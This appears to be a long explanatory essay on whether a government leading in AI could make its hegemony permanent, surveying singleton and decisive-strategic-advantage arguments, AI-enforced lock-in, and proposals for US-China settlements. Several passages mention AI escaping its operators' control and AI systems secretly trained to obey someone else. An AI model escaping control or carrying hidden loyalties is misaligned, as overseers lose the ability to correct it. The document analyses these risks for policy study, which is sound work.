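# Could a government with AI dominance sustain a stable hegemony?

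## What a stable hegemony would be and why rivals matter

Artificial intelligence (AI) is becoming a source of national power, as steam engines, oil and nuclear physics did before it. Governments use it in weapons, intelligence work and research, and AI firms use it to speed up their own progress. A government far ahead of all others in AI might also gain a wide lead in wealth and military strength. Scholars disagree about how long that lead could last and what the government would have to do to keep it.

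The simplest version of the problem involves two states. The leader has AI systems that no other state can match. The follower is trying to build comparable ones, and the leader expects it to succeed eventually through independent discovery, purchase, copying or theft (collectively called diffusion). Until then, the leader can try to widen the gap, stop the follower's programme, or bargain from a strong position, but it will lose these options once the follower catches up.

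Rivals matter because each of these choices depends on what the follower will be able to do later. The follower can also anticipate the choice, and if it expects permanent subordination, it has a reason to resist early, while resistance might still work.

### Four terms for a dominant position

Unipolarity is a distribution of power in which one state is far stronger than any other, whether or not it sets the rules. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, in *International Relations Theory and the Consequences of Unipolarity*, use the standard definition of a "pole" as a state that has an especially large share of the resources states can use to get their way, and that excels in every category: population and territory, natural resources, economy, military strength and competent institutions. A unipolar system has only one such state. Their example is the United States after the Soviet collapse.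 In 2009 it produced 23% of world output and accounted for 43% of world military spending, while spending only about 4% of its own GDP on its military. Such a state still does not always get what it wants. North Korea, for example, tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 over American objections.

Hegemony is a position in which one state is strong enough to set and enforce the main rules between states, while other states continue to exist. Ikenberry and colleagues distinguish hegemony, which is a political relationship, from unipolarity, which is about resources. The United States was a hegemon among the non-communist countries after 1945. It had the largest role in designing the Bretton Woods monetary system, in which members tied their currencies to the dollar, and it led the alliances that protected most of them. The world had two poles at the time, so a state can be a hegemon over part of the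 world without being the only pole. A state can also be the only pole and still fail to control a small, poor adversary.

A singleton goes much further. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used the word for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control major matters such as taxation and the allocation of territory. No singleton has ever existed, but a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic could be one. Bostrom's definition also covers a moral code that enforces itself, if nearly everyone adopts it and it is strict enough to coordinate world society. A singleton therefore need not be one country's rule over the rest, although a country with a large technological lead might create one by ruling the others.

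Decisive strategic advantage, also Bostrom's term, means technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Its holder may decline to use it, so it differs from a singleton, which is an order that already exists. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry in an online reference work, adds that the advantage is relative to its time. A modern armoured division with fuel and ammunition might have conquered any kingdom in the year 1000, but one division gives no state such an advantage today. A state also lacks a decisive strategic advantage if it can ruin its enemies but cannot stop them from ruining it in return.

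None of these positions follows automatically from having the best AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues in *National Power After AI* that major innovations strengthen whoever leads and also change which assets are valuable. Railways, for example, favoured countries rich in the raw materials for steel. AI could similarly raise the value of assets a follower already has, such as a large industrial base or extensive data on its own population, and lower the value of some of the leader's.

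Segal points out in *The AI Balance of Power* that private firms build the most capable American AI systems and understand them better than officials do. The American government therefore has to obtain these systems from companies, by purchase, persuasion or law, before it can use a lead in AI against anyone. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025. The Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of Anthropic's models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. In China, by Segal's account, the Communist Party is clearly in command of the firms, even where their interests differ from its own.

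### What "stable" can mean

People who ask whether such a position would be stable can mean at least three things.

People who call a hegemony stable may mean that the same state stays on top, that no major war occurs, or that the order's rules and institutions survive after the leader loses its advantage.

A leader can keep first place without keeping the peace, for example by crushing a rising rival in a large war. If it instead hands over power gradually, under rules that both sides accept, it avoids war and preserves the order but gives up first place. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, both products of Bretton Woods, still operate although the American share of world output is well below its level at the end of the Second World War, which is some evidence that institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the United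 States remained the strongest state throughout.

Much of the disagreement about AI and hegemony comes from this ambiguity. In *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, Monteiro separates the question of whether a unipolar world can last from whether it is peaceful, and argues that it can last in a world with nuclear weapons. Ikenberry and colleagues expect unipolarity to give way eventually to another distribution of power. That forecast would alarm a government determined to stay on top, but it need not alarm a reader who cares mainly about whether the rules survive.

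A stable hegemony could still be a bad outcome. Bostrom observes that rivals limit the damage when a state goes wrong. Competitors can overtake a country with a ruinous economic system, its people can emigrate, and better-run neighbours can serve as models for reform. A bad singleton would remove all of these remedies, and the more stable it was, the longer the harm would last. A hegemon raises a milder form of this worry, since other states would still exist but it might limit what they can do.

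### Three ways to last

A leader that wants its position to survive the follower's progress has three broad options.

A government with AI dominance can try to stay ahead forever. This requires its AI systems to improve at least as fast as its rivals' in whatever matters for power, with no long pause. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a school of thought that expects this to become easy once AI does most AI research, because any lead would then widen by itself. Bostrom thinks that a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level, might be permanent.

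A state with AI dominance can prevent others from catching up by watching for rival programmes and stopping them, through threats, sabotage or force, for as long as the danger lasts. It would then not need to advance its own technology, but it could not let its monitoring lapse, and each new government would have to be willing to act.

Alternatively, the leader can accept that it will lose its edge and agree on terms that will last after the follower catches up. It gives the follower something now, such as security guarantees or a share of the economic benefits, in return for rules that both will still prefer to keep when they are equals.

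In practice a government could combine prevention and settlement. Some of the proposals that Amadori and colleagues collect would have a coalition of democracies win the AI race and then press its rivals into a non-proliferation agreement, under which most states would give up the most dangerous systems. If that agreement holds only while the coalition can punish violations, it is a form of prevention, even if it is written as a settlement, and it would fail once the coalition lost that ability.

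### The commitment problem

A settlement faces a commitment problem, which goodwill alone does not remove. Both sides would gain from a deal, but one cannot trust the other to keep it once power has shifted.

As a hypothetical example, suppose two states divide something worth 100 points in each of ten decades, or 1,000 in all. The leader has a 90% chance of winning a war today, the winner would take everything, and each side would lose 100 points by fighting. War now is worth 800 points to the leader (90% of 1,000, less 100) and nothing to the follower (10% of 1,000, less 100). Both would do better with a peaceful split that gave the leader 850 points and the follower 150.

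Now suppose that the follower catches up after the first decade. It could then fight on even terms for the remaining 900 points, which would be worth 350 to it (half of 900, less 100), so it would no longer settle for 150, even if it had promised to. The leader could expect at most 650 from peace, even if it kept all 100 points from the first decade, and it does better by attacking at once. The war destroys 200 points that the two could have shared. A war like this, started now because the attacker expects to be weaker later, is called a preventive war.

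The leader's promises are also hard to believe. A follower that gives up its AI programme in exchange for a share of the benefits loses its means to punish the leader if the leader later cuts that share.

A deal can sometimes hold despite this problem. In the example, if the follower would lose more than 300 points in a war between equals, it would get less from fighting than the 150 points the deal gives it, so it would keep the deal. Nuclear weapons may make war that destructive, and they would also make an early attack less attractive to the leader. Inspections can help where the main fear is hidden cheating, but they help less where each side can see that the other will soon be strong enough to demand new terms.

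### Who leads, and what the two governments want

At the end of 2026 the United States leads in AI and China is second, with the best Chinese models months behind the best American ones. Segal calls the AI world bipolar. The United States produced forty notable models in 2024, China fifteen and Europe three. In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing performance of the world's clusters of graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, and China had 15%. The United States has a clear lead in computing power, but these figures fall far short of showing a decisive strategic advantage.

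The US government has made dominance in AI an explicit goal. A January 2025 executive order, reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, made it policy to "sustain and enhance" America's global AI dominance. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". On its *AI Action Plan* website, the government argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap the economic and security benefits. This is a claim about hegemony because it treats a technological lead as a way to set the rules.

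The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) rejects "the ill-fated concept of global domination" for the United States and criticises earlier American elites for pursuing it. It also calls for American technology and standards, particularly in AI, to "drive the world forward", and for the country to remain the world's most powerful "for decades to come". These aims amount to a long-lasting American lead, with American standards, in a world still made up of sovereign states, which is far short of a singleton.

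The strategy also commits the United States to preventing any other nation from becoming dominant enough to threaten American interests. A Chinese official could apply the same principle to the United States.

Trump has shown little interest in a settlement. In September 2026, just after a summit with President Xi Jinping of China, he turned down combining the two countries' efforts on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Days earlier, at the United Nations, he had rejected international supervision of AI, the New Indian Express reported in *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'* (2026). An order he signed that month replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" as the official term, so the phrase in recent American documents does not necessarily mean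 a machine that surpasses humans. In October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026).

The Chinese government says that it wants to lead the world in AI but does not seek hegemony. In its 2017 AI development plan, the State Council set the goal of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Xi told the Communist Party's congress in 2022 that China would never seek hegemony, whatever stage of development it reached. In the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, Beijing opposed using technological monopolies and coercive measures to hold back other countries' AI.

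Both governments say they do not seek domination, but neither can safely rely on the other's word. A government that is behind has every reason to denounce monopolies, so its statements at that stage are poor evidence of what it would do if it took the lead.

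## The view that an AI lead could be made permanent

Every earlier dominant power has eventually declined. Its rulers died and their successors wanted different things, its officials and soldiers stopped obeying, or other states copied its technology and overtook it. Some writers on AI think a government with sufficiently advanced AI could remove each of these causes and might then stay dominant for centuries or longer.

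On this view, the leader would first have to turn a temporary lead into enough power to stop every rival from catching up. It would then have to keep its own institutions from decaying or changing course.

### From a lead to a singleton

In his 2005 note, Bostrom judged it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He pointed to the growth of political units from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations. This trend is weak evidence on its own, since empires have also broken up and the number of sovereign states has risen sharply since 1945.

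Bostrom also described a more direct route, in which an agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing with atomic precision) could prevent others from catching up, especially in the technologies its own security depended on. It could let other countries keep pace in medicine or farming, for example. Once formed, a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies became good enough to prevent internal challenges. Bostrom did not claim they would, and he noted that wider use of cryptography could make some centrally controlled singletons harder to establish.

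He returned to the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A superintelligence is an AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and "takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to that level. According to *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) summary of the relevant chapter, a project gains a decisive strategic advantage if it is far enough ahead of all the others in capability. In several past technology races, the leader was a few months to a few years ahead. A gap of that size would matter little in a decades-long takeoff, but if takeoff lasted weeks, the leading project might finish before the next one started. Even a project that started soon after the leader could be far behind when the leader reached superintelligence, because progress might be fastest near the end.

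The United States was in a partly similar position between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons, but it did not use them to conquer its rivals. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on Bostrom's chapter, gives three reasons why human organisations hold back. First, people and states avoid large gambles, and few people would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. Second, conspirators have reason to fear each other, because a majority that seizes power may later split, and one part may turn on the rest. Third, an attack on twenty Soviet cities would have killed enormous numbers of people, and the American public might not have supported it.

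AI could weaken some of these restraints. Dialogue Review repeats Bostrom's hypothetical of a country that could disarm all others at the press of a button, with no deaths or damage to property, which would remove most of the drawbacks of disarming them. AI might also make a government less dependent on people who could turn against it. But Bostrom's argument is strongest for an AI that acts on its own behalf and has no human caution. A government that used AI would still consist of people, who might refuse to risk a secure country on an untested plan even if their advisers thought it would probably work.

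### Why a short lead might be enough

Bostrom's argument is easier to make if takeoff is sudden, but a lead might also be decisive if progress were gradual. The AI researcher Paul Christiano expected the arrival of advanced AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) estimated at least a 30% chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a world.

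Kokotajlo drew his evidence from military history. On the Elo scale, which ranks chess players, a player with 400 more points than an opponent wins about 90% of the time. Kokotajlo, who said he was no historian, estimated that several times in the past 300 years the strongest state was at least 400 points ahead of the whole world of 30 years earlier. He thought, for example, that the Germany of 1939 could probably have beaten the entire world of 1910. Some technologies changed even faster. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was enough to defeat the rest of the world in that period, a lead of between four months and three years could be enough when progress is 10 to 100 times as fast.

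The faster AI improves, the larger the lead that a given time lag produces. If the capability of a country's AI doubles every year, a rival one year behind has half the leader's capability. If capability doubles every month, a rival one year behind is twelve doublings behind, and the leader has 4,096 times its capability (2 to the power of 12). At that pace, a three-month lag would give the leader eight times the rival's capability. These numbers measure an abstract "capability", and nobody knows how much military power a given multiple would bring.

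Kokotajlo also explained how a leader might keep its lead. In his model, every project can use all public discoveries plus any it has kept secret, so the project with the most secrets is ahead, even if the rest of the world makes more discoveries in total. He expected research to speed up much more than leaks and spying, because spies would still have to work through people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still took four more years to build its own atomic bomb. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo thought that secrets leak much more easily from a whole economy than from one AI project.

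### What the follower does in the meantime

The factor of 4,096 depends on when the follower speeds up. Suppose each country moves from yearly to monthly doubling once its own AI can do most of the research. The leader gets there a year before the follower and doubles its capability twelve times in that year, so it ends up 4,096 times as capable. If both countries instead speed up in the same month, because the discoveries behind the change are public or the follower steals them, the leader is still only twice as capable. The follower then needs one month, rather than a year, to reach the leader's present level.

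Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) that he had made a closely related mistake in his own argument by confusing a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. He compared two projects that keep all their discoveries secret to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second car remains three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally, and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead during the twentieth century.

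He still believed that a shorter lead is enough when progress is faster, and that leads of this length are reasonably common, but he no longer thought that a leader could easily keep that lead.

Even a government that stayed a full year ahead in AI would have limited time to exploit its lead, because in twelve months the follower would have the AI that the leader has today. If today's AI can design a secure computer network or a reliable way to hide missiles, the follower would soon have those too, and the leader's newer systems might not be able to defeat them. AI progress might also reach a limit, and the follower would then catch up a year later.

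Within that year, the leader would therefore have to achieve something that the follower could not undo by catching up. It could disarm the follower, destroy or take over its data centres, or cut off its supply of chips for good. The EA Forum's entry on decisive strategic advantage notes that domination may require safety from future attacks as well as existing ones. Even if its software improved every month, the leader would still need time to build factories, test weapons and train the people who use them. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale lists these physical delays among the main criticisms of the idea, along with the difficulty of fitting a new weapon into existing forces.

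### Stopping every other programme

Amadori and colleagues describe, without endorsing it, a "dominance doctrine" whose supporters expect the leader to meet this deadline. They expect any lead to widen by itself once AI does most AI research. If a shortage of chips or energy slows the work, they think AI will help to design and produce more. They also expect the leader to use AI to develop weapons and defences, such as cyberattacks that leave an enemy unable to retaliate, huge swarms of drones, and robot factories that produce missile interceptors by the thousand. In their view, the leader could then make its dominance permanent by stopping all other AI programmes through threats or attacks.

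Anthropic has made a similar claim about its own industry. In a pitch to investors, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, it predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Chinese models are still only months behind, so no company has yet gained such a lead.

Whether a leader could dominate its rivals by threat alone depends partly on whether it can safely reveal its weapon. Pimpale distinguishes capabilities that still work after an enemy learns about them, as nuclear weapons do, from those that work only while they are secret. The leader could show a rival the first kind and demand that the rival close its AI programme, perhaps without having to attack. If its weapon were a hidden way into the rival's computer networks, a demand might prompt the rival to find and close the gap, so the leader would have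 to attack without warning.

Pimpale's definition also includes political will. Under it, a government has a decisive strategic advantage only if it could stop all others from developing stronger technology while continuing its own work, and might plausibly choose to. A disease that killed 99% of humanity might give a terrorist group such an advantage, but not a democratic government, which would never use it. Bostrom, by contrast, allows that a state can have the advantage and decline to use it. Pimpale's definition fits the question of permanence better, because a leader that never acts will eventually face an equal.

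*Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that several groups are unlikely to hold a decisive advantage one after another, because the first would use it to entrench its own influence. Pimpale adds that the leader would have an incentive to take the first workable opportunity, since a rival might catch up while the leader waited for a better one. Both arguments depend on the leader knowing how strong it is, and a government unsure whether its plan would work might well wait.

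Some people who take this possibility seriously do not want a government to pursue it. According to Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, he now proposes roughly a decade of slower and more transparent AI development, partly to avoid concentrating unprecedented power in a few hands.

### How a regime might preserve itself

A leader that stopped all its rivals could still decay from within. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, sets out how AI might prevent this. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the tasks people do. Lock-in is when an institution or set of values persists for a very long time because nothing can change it. The philosopher William MacAskill summarises and extends their argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, which researches the effects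 of advanced AI.

MacAskill accepts that civilisation has changed constantly until now, but he denies that it must keep changing. Past change is a poor guide to the future if the causes of that change disappear. A roulette ball, for example, moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always comes to rest in one slot.

Regimes have sometimes ended because their rulers died. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s copying his mind onto a computer or training an AI to imitate him closely. Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, and his regime might have continued indefinitely. Treatments that stopped ageing could keep a biological ruler in power in the same way. This argument assumes that at least one of these technologies will work and that a ruler would keep the same aims for centuries, although MacAskill thinks people may eventually be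 able to make their own beliefs and preferences permanent.

Institutions also change because each generation interprets its inheritance differently. Under the scheme in *AGI and Lock-in*, a government would train an AGI to understand a constitution and have the goal of enforcing it. The government would store copies of the AGI in several places so that no single attack could destroy them all, and would occasionally reload the original to check that newer systems still followed the constitution. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means. The scheme would work only if engineers could give an AI a precise goal and verify that it had that goal. If they got the goal slightly wrong, the copies would preserve the mistake.

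A ruler with a clear purpose still needs others to carry out orders, and governments have fallen when soldiers refused to fire on crowds. AI systems and robots could take over the work of the army and the police, and the AGI that enforced the constitution could monitor these machines for signs of disloyalty. MacAskill suggests that most members of a future society may be AIs whose makers chose their preferences. These AIs would support the regime sincerely, so it would have little need to watch them. A government could rely on such systems only if no official, programmer or foreign agent had secretly trained them to obey someone else. Secret loyalties would matter most during a coup or a disputed succession.

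A hegemon with no serious rival would also escape most of the foreign competition that has brought down badly run states. This point depends on the earlier argument's conclusion that the leader has already stopped everyone else. MacAskill starts his description of the enforced constitution by supposing that a global hegemon exists, so he explains how dominance might last but not how a government would achieve it.

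New inventions could still upset the order, as gunpowder and the printing press once did. MacAskill expects this danger to end if the regime survives until "technological maturity", a hypothetical point at which society has discovered essentially everything it can.

MacAskill thinks a world government could make its power permanent in stages. If it was very likely to hold power for ten years, it could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then use those twenty to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the risk of losing power falls fast enough. A regime with a constant 10% chance of losing power each decade has about a 35% chance of surviving a century and almost no chance of surviving a thousand years. If the risk starts at 10% and halves every decade, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 81%. MacAskill gives reasons why the risk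 might fall, but nobody can measure how quickly, and an unforeseen invention could raise it again.

Some people who rely on the idea of lock-in admit the evidence for it is thin. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* names lock-in as one of the weakest points in a series of essays about the importance of this century, and calls the original discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* offers a more detailed argument, but it too concerns technologies that do not yet exist.

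### Objections and replies

Christiano doubts that a small group could get far enough ahead of the world in the first place. In a contribution to Grace's reading group, he argued that new technologies usually spread, because their owners gain most by selling them widely, and that a small group does research more slowly than everyone else combined. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world.

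This is a good objection to the idea that one company could dominate the world, but a large state starts from a much stronger position. A country that produces a quarter of the world's output would outproduce all the others combined if its productivity slightly more than tripled and their output stayed the same. In a comment that Kokotajlo quotes in his review, Christiano himself agreed that a major power could plausibly pull ahead in technology and become able to win a war easily.

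The other countries would probably respond, and they could pool their research. Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that a research coalition would be harder to organise than a trade embargo, because progress in AI depends on a few talented people who talk to each other in person. He added that a successful coalition would be another project that might itself gain a decisive advantage. His point about talented people becomes weaker as AI does more of the research, since allies can share an AI system by copying files. His point about a successful coalition still leaves a single government that hopes to dominate at risk of losing to one.

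Pimpale objects that current AI systems take a long time to train, so even a rapid takeoff would last months or years, and several projects might go through it at once without any gaining a massive lead. Kokotajlo replies that progress could be very unevenly distributed. He guesses that having 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a company to gain a decisive advantage, though he gives no calculation for that figure.

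Permanent dominance also requires a government to succeed at several difficult tasks. Suppose it had a 70% chance each of stopping its rivals, keeping control of its AI, preserving its goals, and preventing a coup. If these outcomes were independent, it would have only about a 24% chance of achieving all four. A defender of the argument can reply that the outcomes are linked, because an AI good enough to stop every rival would probably help with the other tasks too. But a more capable AI would also do more damage if it escaped control. Amadori and colleagues point out that people who expect dominance and people who expect human extinction largely agree about how powerful AI will become, and disagree mainly about whether its operators can control it.

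The follower could use the same methods to preserve its own regime. MacAskill notes that individual countries could use AI to lock in their own institutions without any global hegemon. If defence became much easier than attack, a balance of power between such countries could last indefinitely, making the governments of both the leader and its rival permanent. MacAskill still expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than the rest, because even a small lead could become decisive once AI progress accelerates sharply. But a small lead need not become decisive if the follower's progress accelerates at the same time.

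## The view that a temporary lead should be traded for a lasting settlement

A government that expects its rival to catch up can trade its lead for a lasting settlement, but its bargaining position weakens each year it waits. For the settlement to last, both sides have to honor it, the leader while it is still strong enough to break it and the rival after it has grown strong enough to demand better terms.

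### Why some victors limited their own power

The best-known theory of such bargains comes from the study of peace settlements. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) compares the power a state gains by winning a major war to a windfall. The winner can use it to dominate other states, leave them to their disputes, or try to turn its temporary position into a lasting order that they support. To get that order, it has to convince weaker states that it will neither dominate nor abandon them.

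Ikenberry argues that a winning state can trade a temporary lead for a lasting settlement by joining institutions that restrain it. The winner gives up some immediate gains, and in return other states commit to rules that will favour it for a long time. He compares the result to a constitution, under which a party can accept losing an election if it knows that the winners cannot use their term in office to gain a permanent advantage. Roland (2003), in a review of Ikenberry's book, quotes his view that stable orders have "low returns to power and high returns to institutions".

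After each of the three wars Ikenberry studies most closely, the victors relied on institutions more than the previous victors had. In 1815, after Napoleon's defeat, Britain sought to bind the great powers together, but a proposed security guarantee failed, mainly because the governments could not make binding commitments. Russian policy, for example, followed the personal and eccentric views of Tsar Alexander. In 1919 President Woodrow Wilson had more ambitious plans, and European leaders wanted an American security commitment. Ikenberry thinks a bargain was within reach and blames its failure largely on chance circumstances, including Wilson's stubbornness. Between 1944 and 1951 the United States led the creation of the Bretton Woods institutions, the United Nations, NATO and a security treaty with Japan. It tried to bind other states while keeping its own freedom of action, but it had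 to accept some limits too.

Ikenberry expects these bargains to work best when the gap in power is wide and the states are democracies. A wide gap gives the leader more to offer and gives weaker states more reason to want limits on the leader's power. Democracy makes the leader's promise more believable, because foreign governments can see how an open political system makes decisions and can argue their case within it. He also thinks institutions linking democracies are harder to undo.

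The settlement of 1945 is a better precedent for relations among allies than for a deal with a rival. The United States had occupied Japan and much of Germany, and western Europe wanted protection from the Soviet Union, which stayed outside most of the new institutions. A government that leads in AI would need a settlement with its rival, the counterpart of the Soviet Union. Ikenberry thinks Western institutions helped persuade Soviet leaders to accept a united Germany inside NATO, by making the West less likely to exploit Soviet weakness. But the Soviet Union was then in decline, whereas a state that trails in AI expects to rise. Ikenberry also notes that weaker states may refuse to commit themselves if they expect the hegemon's power to fade, since they could get a better deal later.

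Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised the book but doubted that institutions such as NATO and the World Trade Organization effectively limit a hegemon's power. Some other scholars attributed the calm among the rich democracies after the Cold War to American strength, which was too great for anyone to balance. If they are right, the order should weaken as the American lead shrinks, which is when a settlement over AI would have to hold.

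China's conduct in trade is some evidence of how a rising rival treats rules it did not write. In an interview with Maben (2026), *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*, Ikenberry said that Beijing remains committed to the multilateral trading system because it benefits from the system, though it does not share the liberal beliefs behind it. China's trade surpluses had reached $1.2 trillion, so it has good reason to want open markets. China would find it harder to keep rules that limited its AI, because they would restrict something it wants for its own security.

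### What the AI proposals offer a rival

In a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an "entente" of democracies that would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only temporarily. The coalition would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its strategy to promote democracy. As more countries joined, its worst adversaries would become isolated, and eventually they would be better off giving up competition with the democracies in order to receive the benefits of AI and avoid fighting a stronger opponent.

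Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. He thought that, at best, it could lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

The Chinese Communist Party would have an obvious reason to refuse the bargain. It would gain medicines and economic growth, but it would strengthen a coalition that promotes a system of government under which the party could lose power. The bargain would also have to last after the coalition lost its superiority, when the prospect of fighting a stronger opponent would no longer deter the party from breaking it.

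Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a deal that an authoritarian government might find easier to accept. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that once the United States was clearly going to win the race to superintelligence, it should promise not to interfere in its rivals' affairs and share the peaceful benefits of the technology. In return, the rivals would accept safety rules and help stop the spread of dangerous systems. Aschenbrenner expected them to agree because they would know they could not win. He also hoped the offer would prevent a last desperate attempt to sabotage the American programme.

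Aschenbrenner rejected an earlier treaty between close competitors because he thought a secret effort that gained a few months might give the cheater a decisive advantage. He considered such a treaty as fragile as total nuclear disarmament, under which a few hidden bombs could have been decisive. The United States and the Soviet Union could safely reduce their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could have overpowered the other by secretly building more.

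This argument also counts against his own deal, because a rival that signed it and later came close to the frontier would have the same reason to cheat. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which offered help with civilian nuclear technology in exchange for restraint. He notes that American military power ultimately supported that regime, so an AI settlement with the same support might last only as long as the United States stayed ahead.

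The timing is a problem too. If the United States waited until victory was clear, it would make its promise when the rival had the least power to enforce it. A rival that foresaw this would have reason to act sooner, and Aschenbrenner himself expected strong incentives for first strikes during the race.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible futures. In one, tighter export controls and action against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) give American models a lead of 12 to 24 months in 2028. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China wins influence by selling cheaper systems abroad. Anthropic wants the larger lead so that democracies can set the rules for AI and get "favorable terms" from authoritarian states. It expects the lead to give the United States leverage over Beijing on AI governance, trade and strategic competition,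 and to make AI safety talks with Chinese experts more productive.

Anthropic is clearer about what it wants from China than about what China would get in return. It supports dialogue on shared risks but names no limits that the United States would accept in exchange for Beijing's cooperation. It also expects a continuing contest with no finish line. If that is right, the moment of clear victory at which Aschenbrenner would make his offer may never arrive. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies whose access to chips it wants to restrict, so it has a commercial interest in the policy.

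### Tegmark's objection to the race

The physicist Max Tegmark attacked the entente in 2024 as a "suicide race", meaning one in which both sides lose massively if either reaches the finish, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He expects engineers to build AGI before they know how to control it, so the first country to succeed would lose power to its own machines, along with everyone else. He also thinks a Western attempt to win would virtually guarantee a Chinese one, and that both sides would then cut corners on safety.

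Tegmark wants governments to treat AI as they treat aircraft and medicines, by banning any system whose makers cannot show that it meets safety standards. Companies could still build "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control, and use it for science and medicine. He thinks the American and Chinese governments would each adopt such rules out of self-interest once they understood the danger, and would then have a shared interest in getting other countries to follow.

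A supporter of the entente can reply that China might race regardless of what the West does. People who fear permanent dictatorship more than losing control of AI may also think the race is worth the risk. Tegmark answers that even they should not build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it, and that they would do better to develop controllable tools while nuclear deterrence discourages either side from trying to conquer the other.

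Aschenbrenner also takes loss of control seriously, but he sees it as a reason to get further ahead. He argues that a two-year lead would let the United States stop for six months at a critical point to make its systems safer, while a two-month lead would leave no time to do so. His argument holds only if a government that had raced to get ahead would then be willing to stop. Tegmark's plan is also incomplete. Controllable AI can still help design weapons, so the two governments would still need a way to live with a shift in power between them.

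### Why a rival might not believe the promise

The follower would have to trust a state that might soon be strong enough to ignore it before accepting any of these offers. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could make its restraint believable. By restraint they mean a decision not to threaten another country's survival, even with AI that would make this easy.

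They identify two main difficulties. A government's present behaviour reveals little about what it would do with overwhelming power, because that power would free it from the pressures that now restrain it. Its intentions may also change, because new officials take over and existing ones may grow more ambitious as domination becomes possible.

Patell and Guest use a simple game to show how large the penalty for breaking a promise would have to be. The leader promises restraint, and the follower decides whether to attack early. If the follower does not attack, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it. Suppose an aggressive leader values domination at 100 points and would lose 30 in reputation by breaking its promise. It would still gain 70, so the penalty would have to be at least 100 to deter it.

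The leader would not solve the problem by making a sacrifice in advance to show good faith. If it gives up 30 points, it loses them whether or not it later turns on the follower, and domination is still worth 100 points more to it than restraint. The sacrifice would not reveal which leaders were sincere either, because an aggressive leader has the most to gain from avoiding an early attack and would make the same sacrifice.

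Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where the follower is unsure what will happen. For example, a follower that would lose 100 points if the leader dominated it and 40 by attacking early would attack only if it put the risk of domination above 40%. It might think there is a 50% chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 60% chance that the United States would then get it, and a 50% chance that the Americans would use it against other countries. The overall risk would be 15%, so the follower would wait. If it became certain that the United States was about to gain such an advantage, the risk would rise to 50%. American reassurance could still prevent an attack by persuading the follower that the chance of misuse was 30% instead of 50%.

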